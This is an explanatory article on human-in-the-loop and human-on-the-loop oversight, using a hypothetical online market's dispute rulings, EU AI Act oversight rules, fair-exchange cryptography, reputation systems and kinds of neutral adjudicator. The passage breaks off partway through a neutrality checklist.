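# Human-on-the-loop oversight and neutral adjudicators in online games, markets and platforms

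## What it means for a human to be in, on or out of the loop

In human-on-the-loop oversight, software makes decisions on its own while a person supervises it and can stop, change or override what it does. With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect until a person has contributed to it. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves the decisions or can correct them while the system runs. The terms come from research on automation and from the debate over autonomous weapons. They also apply to online games, markets and platforms, where software now helps to decide who cheated, who gets paid and which messages get through.

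An invented market that settles 10,000 deals a day between strangers can illustrate the three positions. In each deal, the buyer pays into escrow, where a third party holds the money until the seller has met the agreed conditions. Settlement is the step that fixes the outcome and releases the money. In 150 of these deals, the two sides disagree. For example, a buyer reports that a camera arrived broken, and the seller answers that it worked when it was shipped. The market's participants are its buyers and sellers, including any firms or AI agents (AI systems that take actions over several steps on someone's behalf) that trade there. The operator is the company that runs the market. The adjudicator decides what happened to the camera and therefore who gets the money, and may be a person, a panel, a vote or software.

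Suppose the operator uses software as the adjudicator. It could require an employee to approve each of the 150 rulings before any money moves, which puts that employee in the loop. It could instead let the money move automatically an hour after each ruling unless an employee monitoring the rulings halts it, which puts that employee on the loop. Or it could let the rulings run with nobody in a position to correct them, which leaves humans out of the loop.

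The two rules have different effects when the employee is out sick. Under the approval rule, 150 disputes a day pile up, and honest buyers and sellers have to wait. Under the supervision rule, the market carries out all 150 rulings on time, including the wrong ones. An employee may never see the other 9,850 deals, so the same market can have a human in or on the loop for some decisions and out of the loop for others.

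### How the terms developed

In 1978 the MIT engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale of automation in a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles. At the lowest level a person does everything, and at the highest the computer acts and ignores the person. Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens revised the scale in 2000. The two staffed arrangements in the example market fall on adjacent levels in the middle of the revised scale. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) sets out both. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion only if the human approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead by itself unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time.

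The loop terms reached a wider public through the debate over weapons. *Losing Humanity* (2012), written by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic to argue for a ban, sorted robotic weapons by "the amount of human involvement in their actions". An in-the-loop weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. An on-the-loop weapon does both under the oversight of an operator who can override it, and an out-of-the-loop weapon does both without any human input. Human Rights Watch also counted an on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision was so limited that the weapon was effectively out of the loop, a qualification that matters well beyond weapons.

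In the same month, the US Department of Defense issued its own rules, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), which used different wording. The directive required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it did not specify where in the process the human must be. A 2023 revision kept the phrase. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, said that changing it would have been very significant because the phrase had been central to the American position in talks at the United Nations.

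The Department of Defense's revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), distinguishes semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous weapons. Operator-supervised systems come close to what Human Rights Watch called on the loop. Those that defend bases or crewed vehicles against time-critical or saturation attacks are exempt from the senior review that other autonomous weapons need, presumably because a person who had to approve each shot would be too slow. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, the directive requires it to break off or obtain further operator input before continuing. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes a Pentagon that is pushing AI into weapons while there is still no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

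The terms entered civilian policy in 2019, when the European Commission's expert group on AI published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, a summary by the law firm Kramer Levin, quotes the group's definition of human in the loop as "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system". The group added that this is often neither possible nor desirable. It defined human on the loop as human involvement in the design cycle and monitoring of the system in operation.

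These usages conflict. Human Rights Watch described a human who can intervene as *on* the loop. The employee who watches the market's rulings and can halt any of them is therefore on the loop by the weapons definition and arguably in it by the European one. Baum and Laux point out that computer scientists also use "human in the loop" both for an annotator who labels the training examples for which a learning system's predictions are least certain and for a manager who could in theory override an algorithm's hiring recommendation. Participants who are promised "a human in the loop" therefore learn very little unless the operator specifies which sense it means.

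### The causal test

Kevin Baum, of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, and Johann Laux, of the Oxford Internet Institute, propose asking what causes a decision instead of where the human is in relation to the loop. Their test consists of two definitions.

- A person is *in the loop* of a decision process if and only if, without that person's contribution, no possible run of the process effectively produces a decision.
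- A person is *on the loop* if and only if every default run of the process effectively produces a decision, but there is a possible run in which that person intervenes and prevents, modifies or overrides the decision, or the process itself.

A default run is what happens when nobody outside the process steps in. Under both definitions, a person holds the position because of this causal fact, so a job title or a seat in the control room does not confer it. Baum and Laux call the in-the-loop human a gate and the on-the-loop human a switch. A quick test is whether a decision takes effect if the person does nothing. The person is a gate if it doesn't, and a switch if it does but they could have stopped it.

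The word "effectively" matters because software may compute a ruling in full, yet the ruling has no force until an employee endorses it. The outcome then depends on that endorsement, however routine it has become. A supervisor who watches a sound ruling go through makes no causal difference to it, though Baum and Laux still regard the watching as useful, since the supervisor would have stopped a faulty ruling. When a supervisor does step in, that outcome depends on them. If the market's supervisor changes 6 of the day's 150 rulings, only those 6 outcomes needed a human, whereas an approver is necessary to all 150.

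Whether a human is in, on or out of the loop depends on the process in question. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car that asks for confirmation before it changes lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes by itself in an emergency. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct in the moment, but a driver who can adjust its sensitivity beforehand still has some control over it.

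That last kind of control leads to the three forms of on-the-loop supervision, which differ in timing. In the *synchronous* form, a person monitors the system live and can intervene at once. This is the only form in which a person can change a given decision before it takes effect. In the *asynchronous* form, a person periodically reviews logs or samples and corrects how the system will behave in future, for instance by changing its settings or having it retrained. In the *anticipatory* form, a person sets limits on the system's decisions before it operates.

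Review counts as synchronous if it happens before the decisions take effect, however long the delay. When it comes hours later but still in time, Baum and Laux call it "synchronous with latency". Their example is decisions that go out only after a batch review, which doesn't fit their own definitions well, because a review that must finish before anything goes out is a gate. It would be a switch only if the batch went out at a set time whether or not anyone had looked at it.

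The anticipatory form needs a boundary too, since every design choice limits what a system can later do. Baum and Laux draw it using two roles from EU law, the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. If the example market bought its dispute software from a vendor, the vendor would be the provider and the market's operator the deployer. Setting limits counts as supervision when it targets a live process during the provider's period of operation, concerns a specific context of use, and allows people to inspect the results and revise the limits, whereas a choice that nobody can revisit counts as design. Even with this boundary, "on the loop" covers much more than a person watching a screen. Almost any operator that occasionally revises its rulebook has someone on the loop in the anticipatory sense, so participants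 learn little from the label unless the operator also states which form it uses.

### A spectrum or a difference in kind

The more common view is that the terms are points on a spectrum. Human Rights Watch sorted weapons by how much humans are involved, Kramer Levin's summary describes the European terms as degrees of oversight, and the levels-of-automation scale is by design a ranking. Baum and Laux accept such rankings as a complement to their own scheme, but they object that the human's causal role changes in kind between levels 5 and 6, while the scale presents this change as one more increment.

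*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) also begins with degrees of involvement and expresses them mathematically. It models a decision system as an oracle machine, a concept from computability theory. An oracle machine is a program that at certain points sends a question to an outside source, in this case a person, and continues with the answer. A question counts as a *real query* only if the answer can change which output the machine produces. The person can always halt the machine with no output by writing an emergency-stop symbol, but that option does not make a query real.

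Three set-ups follow. Write *x* for the case, *m* for what the machine computes and *h* for the human's judgment.

- **Trivial monitoring.** The machine asks no real queries. The result is *m(x)* or nothing, and the person can block it but cannot alter it. In mathematical terms the machine computes a total function by itself.
- **Endpoint action.** The machine asks one real query and gives the answer as its output, so the result is *h(m(x))*. This is a many-one reduction of the problem to the human.
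- **Involved interaction.** The machine asks more than one real query, with no limit fixed in advance, and each answer can change what it asks next. This is a Turing reduction that is not also a many-one reduction.

Their example is a route planner. If the planner offers only one route, which the driver can accept or reject, the driver's role is trivial monitoring. If it offers the fastest, the most economical and the most reliable route, the driver who picks one performs an endpoint action. If the driver types "I want to visit my sibling" and the planner asks when, with whom and with what luggage before perhaps suggesting the train, the two are in involved interaction.

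Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction where it is feasible, because the person has more chances to spot a problem and to bring in their own values. But it is then hard to tell whose contribution caused a bad result. They also acknowledge a limit of the mathematics, which treats a fixed series of 20 yes-or-no questions as computationally equivalent to one choice among 2²⁰ (over a million) options, even though no human could make that choice.

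The same employee can be classified differently under the formal scheme and the causal test. Suppose an employee may only approve or refuse a ruling, and a refusal ends the matter. Chiodo and colleagues call this trivial monitoring, which they equate with a human on the loop who can only stop the process. For Baum and Laux, it is a gate, and the employee is in the loop. The take-it-or-leave-it route planner is ambiguous in the same way, because the car follows the route only if the driver chooses to follow it.

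Both approaches are reasonable. Chiodo and colleagues measure how far the person can shape the content of a decision, while Baum and Laux ask what happens by default if the person does not act. For a system that moves money or bans players, the default seems the better place to start, because it determines who bears the loss when the human is slow, absent or overloaded. Influence over content also matters, because an approver who can only say yes or no cannot, for example, award a buyer half the price of a camera that takes pictures but will not zoom.

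Baum and Laux also ask whether the person could have reached the same judgment by independent means, which neither the default nor the number of queries shows. A judge who weighs a risk score alongside the case file could have, but a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries only through an augmented-reality overlay could not. In the example market, an employee who reads the messages and looks at the photographs resembles the judge. One who sees only the software's summary of the dispute is closer to the surgeon and is a weaker check on the software, whether they act as a gate or a switch.

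### Three cases, and the problem of appeals

| Arrangement | If the person does nothing | Position |
|---|---|---|
| A cheating ban needs a moderator's signature | The player is not banned | In the loop |
| A payout proceeds unless a referee halts it | The money moves | On the loop, synchronous |
| Staff audit a spam filter every week | The filter goes on blocking as before | On the loop, asynchronous |

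The ban stays in the first row even if the moderator signs every file without reading it. But if the software suspends the player immediately, while the file waits for the moderator, only the permanent ban requires a signature. A player who misses a tournament because of the suspension has been affected by an automated decision, whatever the moderator later decides.

The referee belongs in the second row only if there is time to intervene. If the money leaves a second after the ruling, the referee is not on the loop in any useful sense, even if there is a stop button. Chiodo and colleagues describe a case from March 2018 in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The system first warned its human monitor of the collision 0.2 seconds before impact. A delay before payment gives the referee time to stop it. If participants can use that delay to dispute the outcome, it is called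 a challenge window.

The spam auditor can loosen a threshold or have the filter retrained, which will help next week's messages, but a seller's reply that the filter blocked on Tuesday stays lost. Because nobody was in a position to intervene for that message, a reader who follows Human Rights Watch's qualification might reasonably call the filter an out-of-the-loop system.

An appeal made after a ruling takes effect is harder to classify than any of these. Suppose the market pays the seller at noon, the buyer appeals at six, and a reviewer orders the money returned. The supervision was not synchronous, because the reviewer acted after the ruling took effect. It does not fit the asynchronous form either, which is meant to change the system's future behaviour, because this reviewer changes one past ruling and may leave the software as it was.

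If the money stays in escrow until the time for appeals has run out, the ruling has not yet taken effect, and the reviewer is on the loop with a delay. If the money has already been released, it seems cleaner to treat the appeal as a second decision process. The reviewer is in the loop of the appeal, because no reversal happens without them, but outside the loop of the original ruling, which they can undo but could not have prevented. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses a broader notion of oversight that includes such a reviewer, since it lists the "reversal of faulty decisions" among the forms of oversight. Under any of these readings, appeals still differ from supervision in that the participant chooses which cases the reviewer sees, so a buyer who never complains gets nothing from the arrangement.

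### Human oversight in European law

Baum and Laux argue that human oversight is a particular kind of on-the-loop role, and that lawyers are mistaken when they equate it, as they often do, with a human presence somewhere in the decision. They define an overseer as someone systematically prepared, and in a position, to consciously monitor operations and intervene when necessary, so as to substantially reduce the AI's risks. The overseer stands outside the process, whereas an employee who must click "approve" 150 times a day is part of it and is not overseeing it if they click without thinking.

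The argument bears on two European laws. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. The natural reading is that a human must take part in the decision, which means a gate. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system, which Baum and Laux read as requiring a working switch. They conclude that a well-run switch may protect people better than a perfunctory gate. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice also looked past the formal presence of a human, treating a credit score as an automated decision where a lender relied heavily on it. On Chiodo and colleagues' reading, the lender's employee appeared to make the final decision but in substance only monitored.

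Baum and Laux accept that one person can be both gate and overseer, but warn that this reduces critical distance and encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. They suggest adding an independent overseer at a higher level who looks at patterns across many decisions, or designing the system to flag disagreement with outside benchmarks. An overseer also needs more than the right position. Sterz and colleagues set four conditions for effective oversight: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role.

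The European Commission's *Article 14* page carries the provision as amended to 27 July 2026. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, with measures in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The people who do the overseeing must be able, as appropriate, to do the following:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
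- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a "stop" button or something similar.

Most of this describes a switch, and the power to reverse an output allows correction afterwards. Paragraph 5, however, describes a gate by Baum and Laux's own test. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, with an exception for some police, migration, border and asylum uses. Baum and Laux say they are not trying to explain the Act's own terms, so this hardly refutes their taxonomy, but Article 14 as written mixes both roles.

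The Act's high-risk rules, including Article 14, do not bind anyone yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to a notice by Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's federation, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them days before that date. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products of Annex I. Annex III includes AI that helps to apply the law to the facts of a case in alternative dispute resolution, so a market's dispute software may fall under it, while a spam filter ordinarily will not. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

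## What a neutral adjudicator adds when participants cannot verify each other

The example market needs an adjudicator for its 150 daily disputes because neither side of a deal can check the other's claims. The information that participants cannot check depends on the setting. In online poker, each player holds cards that the others must not see, and would gain by lying about them. In a sale, the buyer cannot see whether the seller packed a working camera, and the seller cannot see what the buyer found in the box. In a bet on an election, both sides depend on a fact that neither controls, and the loser has a reason to contest it.

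Participants may be unable to verify each other's hidden information, each other's performance, or facts about the world. A neutral adjudicator, which has no stake in who wins and does not depend on any participant for appointment or pay, can help with all three problems. Cryptography and reputation scores can also help with some of them, often more cheaply.

### Why two strangers cannot guarantee a fair exchange

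Performance is the problem that two parties provably cannot solve alone. Suppose Alice sells Bob a digital file for digital money, and each will recognise the other's item on receiving it. A protocol is a set of rules for who sends which message when. In *Fair Exchange*, Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner set three requirements for a fair protocol. First, if both sides follow the rules, still want the exchange and offer what they described, each gets the other's item. Second, anyone who follows the rules eventually finishes, whether the exchange succeeds or aborts. Third, if one side cheats, an honest participant neither gains nor loses anything valuable.

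Even and Yacobi proved in 1980 that no protocol can meet these requirements between two distrustful parties on their own. As Pagnia and colleagues retell it, the proof starts by supposing the opposite:

1. A fair protocol exists. It has to end, so it consists of a finite number of messages.
2. One of Bob's messages must therefore complete what Alice needs. Before it arrives she cannot reconstruct his payment, and afterwards she can.
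3. Bob distrusts Alice, so he will send that message only if he already has enough to reconstruct her file.
4. At that moment Bob has the file and Alice does not have the payment. If he stops there, he keeps both, so the protocol was not fair after all.

The cryptographer Micali explains the problem informally in *Fair Electronic Exchange with Invisible Trusted Parties*. The exchange begins with neither side having what it wants and should end with both having it. Because messages do not cross at the same instant, at some point only one side is satisfied, and that side can walk away. Better timing does not solve the problem. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved a similar impossibility for a synchronous network, unless everyone already trusts some identified process.

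Even, Goldreich and Lempel (1985) point out in *A Randomized Protocol for Signing Contracts* that the 1980 proof covers only protocols in which a single message takes a party from knowing nothing about the other's signature to being able to compute all of it. Their own protocol falls outside the proof because it releases the secrets one bit at a time. If one party quits early, the other can compute the rest, and at a late stage this takes at most about twice as much work as the party who quit would need. The result is only approximately fair, and it assumes that both sides have similar computing power, which is not true of a shopper and a large company. The method also cannot be used to exchange a camera, because the seller cannot hand it over in instalments.

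Two parties who cannot verify each other can easily exchange items through a trusted third party, which checks both items and passes them on only if both are right. Micali notes that if every deal goes through the third party, it must run day and night, becomes a bottleneck, and is liable for whatever it loses. For these reasons, some designs call on it only in a dispute.

The third party also needs a way to put things right, and Pagnia and colleagues describe three. It may be able to produce the missing item, for example by issuing a replacement for a contract that one side refuses to sign. It may be able to revoke what one side has received, as with a card payment. Otherwise it can offer compensation, which is riskier because a participant who did receive the item may claim compensation too. The market's adjudicator cannot produce a camera, so it depends on being able to hold or reverse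 the payment.

### What cryptography can replace

Two players can handle hidden information surprisingly well without a neutral adjudicator. In *Mental Poker*, Shamir, Rivest and Adleman (1979) asked whether two people who might both cheat can play poker over the telephone, without cards. A fair deal must give each player a hand the other knows nothing about, never deal the same card to both, and make all hands equally likely. After the game, each player must be able to check that the other played honestly.

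"Mental Poker" first answers that two players cannot deal cards fairly by exchanging messages without a neutral dealer. The proof uses a deck of three cards, X, Y and Z, with one dealt to each player. Suppose that after some messages Alice has X and Bob has Y. Given the same messages, X cannot be the only card Alice could have held, or Bob could work out her card. Nor could she have held any of the three, because then whatever card Bob held might also be hers. So there are two cards she could have held, and by the same reasoning there are two for Bob. Two pairs from a deck of three must overlap, so both players could end up with the same card.

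Their second answer is that it can be done, and they leave readers to work out why the two answers do not conflict. The explanation is that the proof lets Bob search through every computation Alice might have made, while the method relies on that search being too long to carry out. It uses encryption that commutes, so that if Alice and Bob have both encrypted a card, they can remove the two layers in either order. One such method raises the card's number to a secret power and keeps the remainder after division by a large number that both players know. The deal then goes like this:

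1. Bob encrypts every card with his key, shuffles them and sends them to Alice.
2. Alice picks one at random and returns it. Bob decrypts it, and this is his card.
3. Alice picks another, adds her own layer of encryption and sends it to Bob.
4. Bob removes his layer and sends it back. He cannot read the card, because her layer is still on it. Alice removes that layer and has her card.
5. When the game is over, both reveal their keys and check each other's moves.

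This encryption leaks a little information because it preserves whether a card's number is a perfect square in modular arithmetic, which lets a player tell some groups of cards apart. Goldwasser and Micali (1982) devised an encryption scheme that prevents such leaks, assuming a certain problem in number theory is hard, and applied it to mental poker.

Secure multiparty computation extends the idea from cards to almost any calculation. Several people enter private numbers and learn only the result, such as the winner and the price in an auction whose losing bids stay secret. This gives them nearly everything an honest auctioneer would. The exception is the fair exchange problem, because when only two people take part, one of them can generally learn the result first and quit. A poker player who is about to lose can also disconnect, and encryption cannot make that player pay, so even a peer-to-peer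 game may need a referee. Encryption also cannot stop two players at the same table from texting each other their cards.

For facts outside the computer, cryptography offers much less. A digital signature proves that the holder of a key signed a statement, but not that the statement is true. A courier's signed record shows that the courier logged a delivery, even if the box did not contain the goods. People betting on an election can agree to accept a result signed by the electoral authority, but then they are trusting the authority. If the signed result is false, the payouts will be wrong even if the software calculates them correctly.

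Even a third party cannot verify some facts. Pagnia and colleagues note that a trustee can confirm that a program is the standard version by comparing its digital fingerprint with a published one, but cannot verify a promise of "high performance". Only the recipient knows when an item arrived, so the trustee cannot tell whether a digital birthday present came too late. A human adjudicator has the same limits and must rely on judgment, weighing photographs, messages and past conduct. A realistic estimate of an adjudicator's value should therefore assume that it puts right most cheated deals and misses the rest.

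### A trust baseline in numbers

One way to assess what a neutral adjudicator adds is to work out the trust baseline, which here means the least assurance about strangers' conduct that a participant can count on before dealing with them. Suppose a trader gains 10 from an honest deal, loses 5 when cheated, and cannot tell which strangers are honest. Without an adjudicator, trading with strangers is profitable on average only if more than a third of them are honest.

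If an adjudicator restores the loss in 80% of cheated deals, the trader loses an average of 1 per cheated deal instead of 5, and the threshold falls to one honest stranger in eleven, or about 9%. If the adjudicator charges a fee of 0.5 on every deal, the threshold rises to about 14%.

| Arrangement | Average result of a deal | Trade pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| No adjudicator | 10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) | 1/3, or 33% |
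| Loss restored in 80% of cases | 10*p* − 1(1 − *p*) | 1/11, or 9% |
| The same, with a fee of 0.5 | 10*p* − 1(1 − *p*) − 0.5 | 3/22, or 14% |

The same figures show when the fee is not worth paying. The adjudicator recovers an average of 4 from each cheated deal, so if 95% of strangers are honest, it is worth only 0.2 per deal, less than half its fee. By this calculation, traders should decline the service wherever more than 87.5% of strangers are honest. But the calculation treats *p* as fixed, so it cannot show whether people are honest mainly because the adjudicator is there, in which case declining would be a mistake.

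The calculation also leaves out wrong rulings. Suppose the adjudicator upholds a false complaint in 5% of honest deals, so that the honest trader loses 5 instead of earning 10. The threshold rises only from about 14% to about 15%, but the average honest deal now brings 9.25 before the fee. Such errors therefore do little to keep traders out of a suspicious market, and they cost traders most in an honest one, where more deals are honest. The calculation ignores the time it takes to complain, too, and the possibility that a trader cannot afford even one loss of 5.

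The most serious omission is that protection can change who trades. Suppose 40% of strangers are honest before the market introduces an adjudicator, so the average gain per deal is 1. If buyers then stop being careful, and this attracts cheats until only 20% of strangers are honest, the average gain falls to 0.7 after the fee.

In a model from *More Trusting, Less Trust?* (Cai, Jin and colleagues, 2013), buyer protection makes buyers more trusting, which can attract dishonest sellers more than honest ones and encourage them to cheat more. Data from the early years of Eachnet, a Chinese counterpart of eBay, fitted the model's predictions. On eBay, however, buyer protection raised the quality of sellers and drove more of the bad ones out, according to *Reputation and Regulations*.

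Both results are plausible, and who pays for the refund may well explain part of the difference. A cheat keeps the profit if the operator compensates the buyer from its own funds, but loses it if the refund comes out of the seller's account. An operator that wants the lower threshold without the influx of cheats should probably recover the money from whoever cheated, which requires some leverage over them.

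### A judge without force

An operator that keeps the buyer's money in escrow can enforce its rulings. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) asked how a judge could be effective without that power. Their examples were the law merchant, a body of commercial rules that private judges are supposed to have applied in medieval Europe, and the trade fairs of Champagne, where a merchant could sell inferior goods and leave before the buyer noticed.

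In their model every deal is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each trader does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would gain if neither cheated. Two honest traders earn 1 each. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns α, which is more than 1, and the partner loses β. If both cheat, which can also stand for refusing to trade, both get nothing. When everyone knows how everyone else has behaved, honesty can survive even if no two traders meet twice, because a cheat's next partner will punish them. When nobody knows anything about a stranger's past, everyone cheats. The judge makes up for the missing knowledge, in these steps:

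1. Before a deal, each trader can pay *Q* to ask the judge whether the other has any unpaid judgments.
2. The two trade, honestly or not.
3. A victim can complain at a cost of *C*, but only after having paid for the query.
4. The judge, who at this stage of the model never errs, awards the victim damages of *J*.
5. The cheat pays or refuses. Paying costs the cheat *f(J)*, which may be more than *J* because moving wealth is itself expensive.
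6. The judge keeps a permanent record of judgments that remain unpaid.

Nobody forces the cheat to pay, but future partners will query the record and refuse to deal with anyone who has not. Traders have their own reason to pay for the query, since without it they could not complain, and their partner would cheat them. Honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning that no trader gains by departing from it while the others keep to it, if and only if

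(1 − *Q*)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ *f(J)* ≥ max[α − 1, *f(C)*].

Here δ is the weight a trader gives to the next deal relative to the present one, and it is close to 1 for people who trade often. The left side is the value of all future honest trade after paying for queries. This value must be at least the cost of the judgment, or the cheat will leave. The judgment must cancel the gain from cheating, which is α − 1, and be large enough to make complaining worthwhile for the victim.

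Milgrom and colleagues give an example that only just satisfies the condition. Cheating brings in 7, a query costs a third, a complaint costs 3, δ is 0.9, and half of any wealth is lost in transfer. To cancel the gain from cheating, the cheat must give up 6. The victim receives 3 of that, which covers the cost of complaining but none of the original loss β. Future trade is worth ⅔ × 0.9/0.1, which is also 6, so the cheat is just willing to pay. The judgment therefore works only by deterrence, an effect that the trust-baseline sum left out. While everyone trades honestly, nobody complains and traders pay only for queries.

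A corrupt judge could exploit such a record by threatening to report a false unpaid judgment unless an honest trader pays a bribe. Milgrom and colleagues show that traders will refuse if they expect one bribe to lead to further demands, and the judge then loses the fee for the query. This defence works only if the temptation to cheat is lower than the level an honest judge could contain. With the other numbers in the example unchanged, α must be at most 6.33, so a market that an honest judge could just sustain at 7 would be open to extortion. Milgrom and colleagues thought it even harder to stop a judge from taking bribes to hide genuine unpaid judgments.

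The model has not held up well as history. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, found that public courts enforced contracts at the fairs. The counts of Champagne ran four tiers of courts, and by the 1260s their fair-wardens could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. The model's logic still stands, but the fairs are not evidence that a judge who cannot enforce rulings is enough. Most operators of online markets resemble the wardens, since they can freeze a payment or close an account. The model's judge is more like a shared blacklist that independent sites consult.

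### Reputation scores and cheap identities

A reputation score records past conduct without needing a judge. On eBay, buyers rate sellers after a sale and anyone can read the ratings, so checking a seller's record takes almost no effort. Scores and adjudication can partly replace each other. *Reputation and Regulations* found that when eBay added buyer protection, the premium buyers would pay a seller with a reputation badge fell.

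Under the law merchant condition, scores restrain a seller only while future sales are worth more than cheating today, so they offer little protection against a seller who is about to retire or has listed one very expensive item. *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortaçsu, 2004) adds that a damaged reputation is less worth protecting. In the paper's model, a seller's effort drops after the first negative rating. The model predicts that further negative ratings then come faster and that sellers with worse records are more likely to leave, and eBay data broadly agreed with both predictions.

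Scores also depend on what participants choose to report. Until May 2008, eBay sellers could answer a bad rating with one of their own, which gave buyers a reason to keep quiet. *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study* (Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan) reports that overall marketplace quality improved after eBay stopped sellers from doing this. Even a frank rating is only one side's account, since no neutral party has inspected the item. And a poker player whose opponent can secretly see every hand may blame the losses on bad luck and never report anything.

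The most serious weakness of reputation scores is that a person with a bad score can often start again under a new name. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modelled a large group of players who meet at random to play a prisoner's dilemma. Some players leave each round and newcomers replace them, and everyone can see each name's full history. If players must keep their names, and no more than half of them leave each round, the group can sustain complete cooperation by treating newcomers well and punishing anyone who cheated in the previous round. This fails when players can change names freely, because a cheat can return as a newcomer and escape the punishment.

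If the group instead threatened to stop cooperating after a single act of cheating, one malicious player, or one person who hit the wrong key, would end cooperation for everyone. Friedman and Resnick prove that when such malice or mistakes are possible, no arrangement achieves substantially more cooperation than distrusting every newcomer. Newcomers, including honest ones, must then accept poor treatment until they have built up a good record.

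An entry fee would let a group trust newcomers at once, because a cheat would have to pay again for each new name, but it would also shut out people for whom joining is worth less than the fee. Friedman and Resnick also propose a certificate that gives each person one pseudonym for life in a given setting, such as a group of chess sites, with no link to their real name. A banned player could not return under a new pseudonym, but all the players would have to trust the issuer never to give anyone a second one.

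## Choosing the adjudicator and testing its neutrality

Milgrom and colleagues begin by assuming an honest judge, but an operator has to find one. It can give the job to its own staff, a panel of other participants, token holders who vote, or an outside professional. These adjudicators differ in cost, speed, expertise and what they stand to gain from a ruling.

### Four kinds of adjudicator

Kalshi, an American prediction market, uses its own staff as adjudicators. Its users trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, such as a ceasefire by a certain date. *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026) reports that Kalshi does not use third parties to resolve its markets and keeps the final say on all of them. Staff can rule quickly, and they know the contracts because their colleagues wrote them. They have no reason to favor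 one trader over another if the company earns the same fee whoever wins and no employee trades. The company may still be reluctant to admit that it wrote a bad contract, or to disappoint its largest customers.

Riot Games, which makes the team game League of Legends, handed part of its policing to players through a system called the Tribunal, since retired. Johansson, Verhagen and Kou (2015), in *I Am Being Watched By The Tribunal*, describe how it worked:

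1. Players reported abusive or disruptive behaviour straight after a game.
2. When a player attracted frequent reports, the system assembled a case from the reports, the chat log and data about the games.
3. Volunteers whose accounts had reached level 20, out of a maximum of 30, voted to punish or pardon. They could skip a case if they felt unsure.
4. If a majority voted to punish, Riot suspended the account, for one day after a first offence and possibly for good after later ones.

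Riot did not disclose how many volunteers judged each case. Peers cost the operator little and can tell an insult from banter better than an outsider can. They gain nothing from a stranger's suspension, though people who have put up with a lot of abuse may be quick to punish. Johansson and colleagues compared 912 posts from League of Legends forums with 1,857 from the forums of Dota 2, a rival game without a Tribunal, and found the League players more positive about the system. But the threads were a convenience sample, and forum users' approval is weak evidence that the verdicts were right.

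Polymarket, Kalshi's rival, leaves disputed bets on its international site to the holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA. Each token carries one vote, and voters in the minority lose part of their stake to the majority. Anyone can buy tokens and vote without a test of expertise. Polymarket's American platform works more like Kalshi. There, according to Polymarket Guide's *What is an Oracle?*, the company's own Markets Team both writes the rules for bets and resolves them.

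A company that accuses someone of registering its trademark as an internet domain name in bad faith can take the case to the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, which appoints an outside specialist lawyer to decide it. The agency has charged $1,500 for a simple case with one panellist, and a decision takes about two months. Panellists must declare conflicts of interest and publish written reasons. But the complainant chooses which of several approved organisations will hear the case, and critics have long objected that this rewards organisations whose panellists side with complainants.

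| Adjudicator | Cost | Speed | Expertise | Interest in the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's staff | Wages | Hours or days | Know the rules and can see internal records | Protecting the company; much worse if insiders also play or trade |
| Panel of peers | Close to nothing | Depends on volunteers | Know the game or trade from the inside | Usually slight, unless friends or colluders join the panel |
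| Token holders | Low for the operator | Two to four days once voting opens | Untested | Can be large, if they have bet on the result |
| Outside professional | Often over $1,000 a case | Weeks | Strong on law and procedure, weaker on the game | None in the case, but may want repeat business |

Cost rules out some of these choices. If the example market sent all 150 daily disputes to professionals at $1,500 each, it would spend $225,000 a day, mostly on disputes over items worth less than the fee. It would do better to use staff or peers for disputes over ordinary cameras and keep professionals for the few over expensive goods. A prediction market is different because a single disputed bet can involve millions of dollars.

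### A checklist for neutrality

Participants can test an adjudicator's neutrality by asking six questions before they put money or a good name at risk.

- Who appoints the adjudicator? Neither side should be able to choose alone. A random draw helps only if neither side controls the list of candidates or the draw itself.
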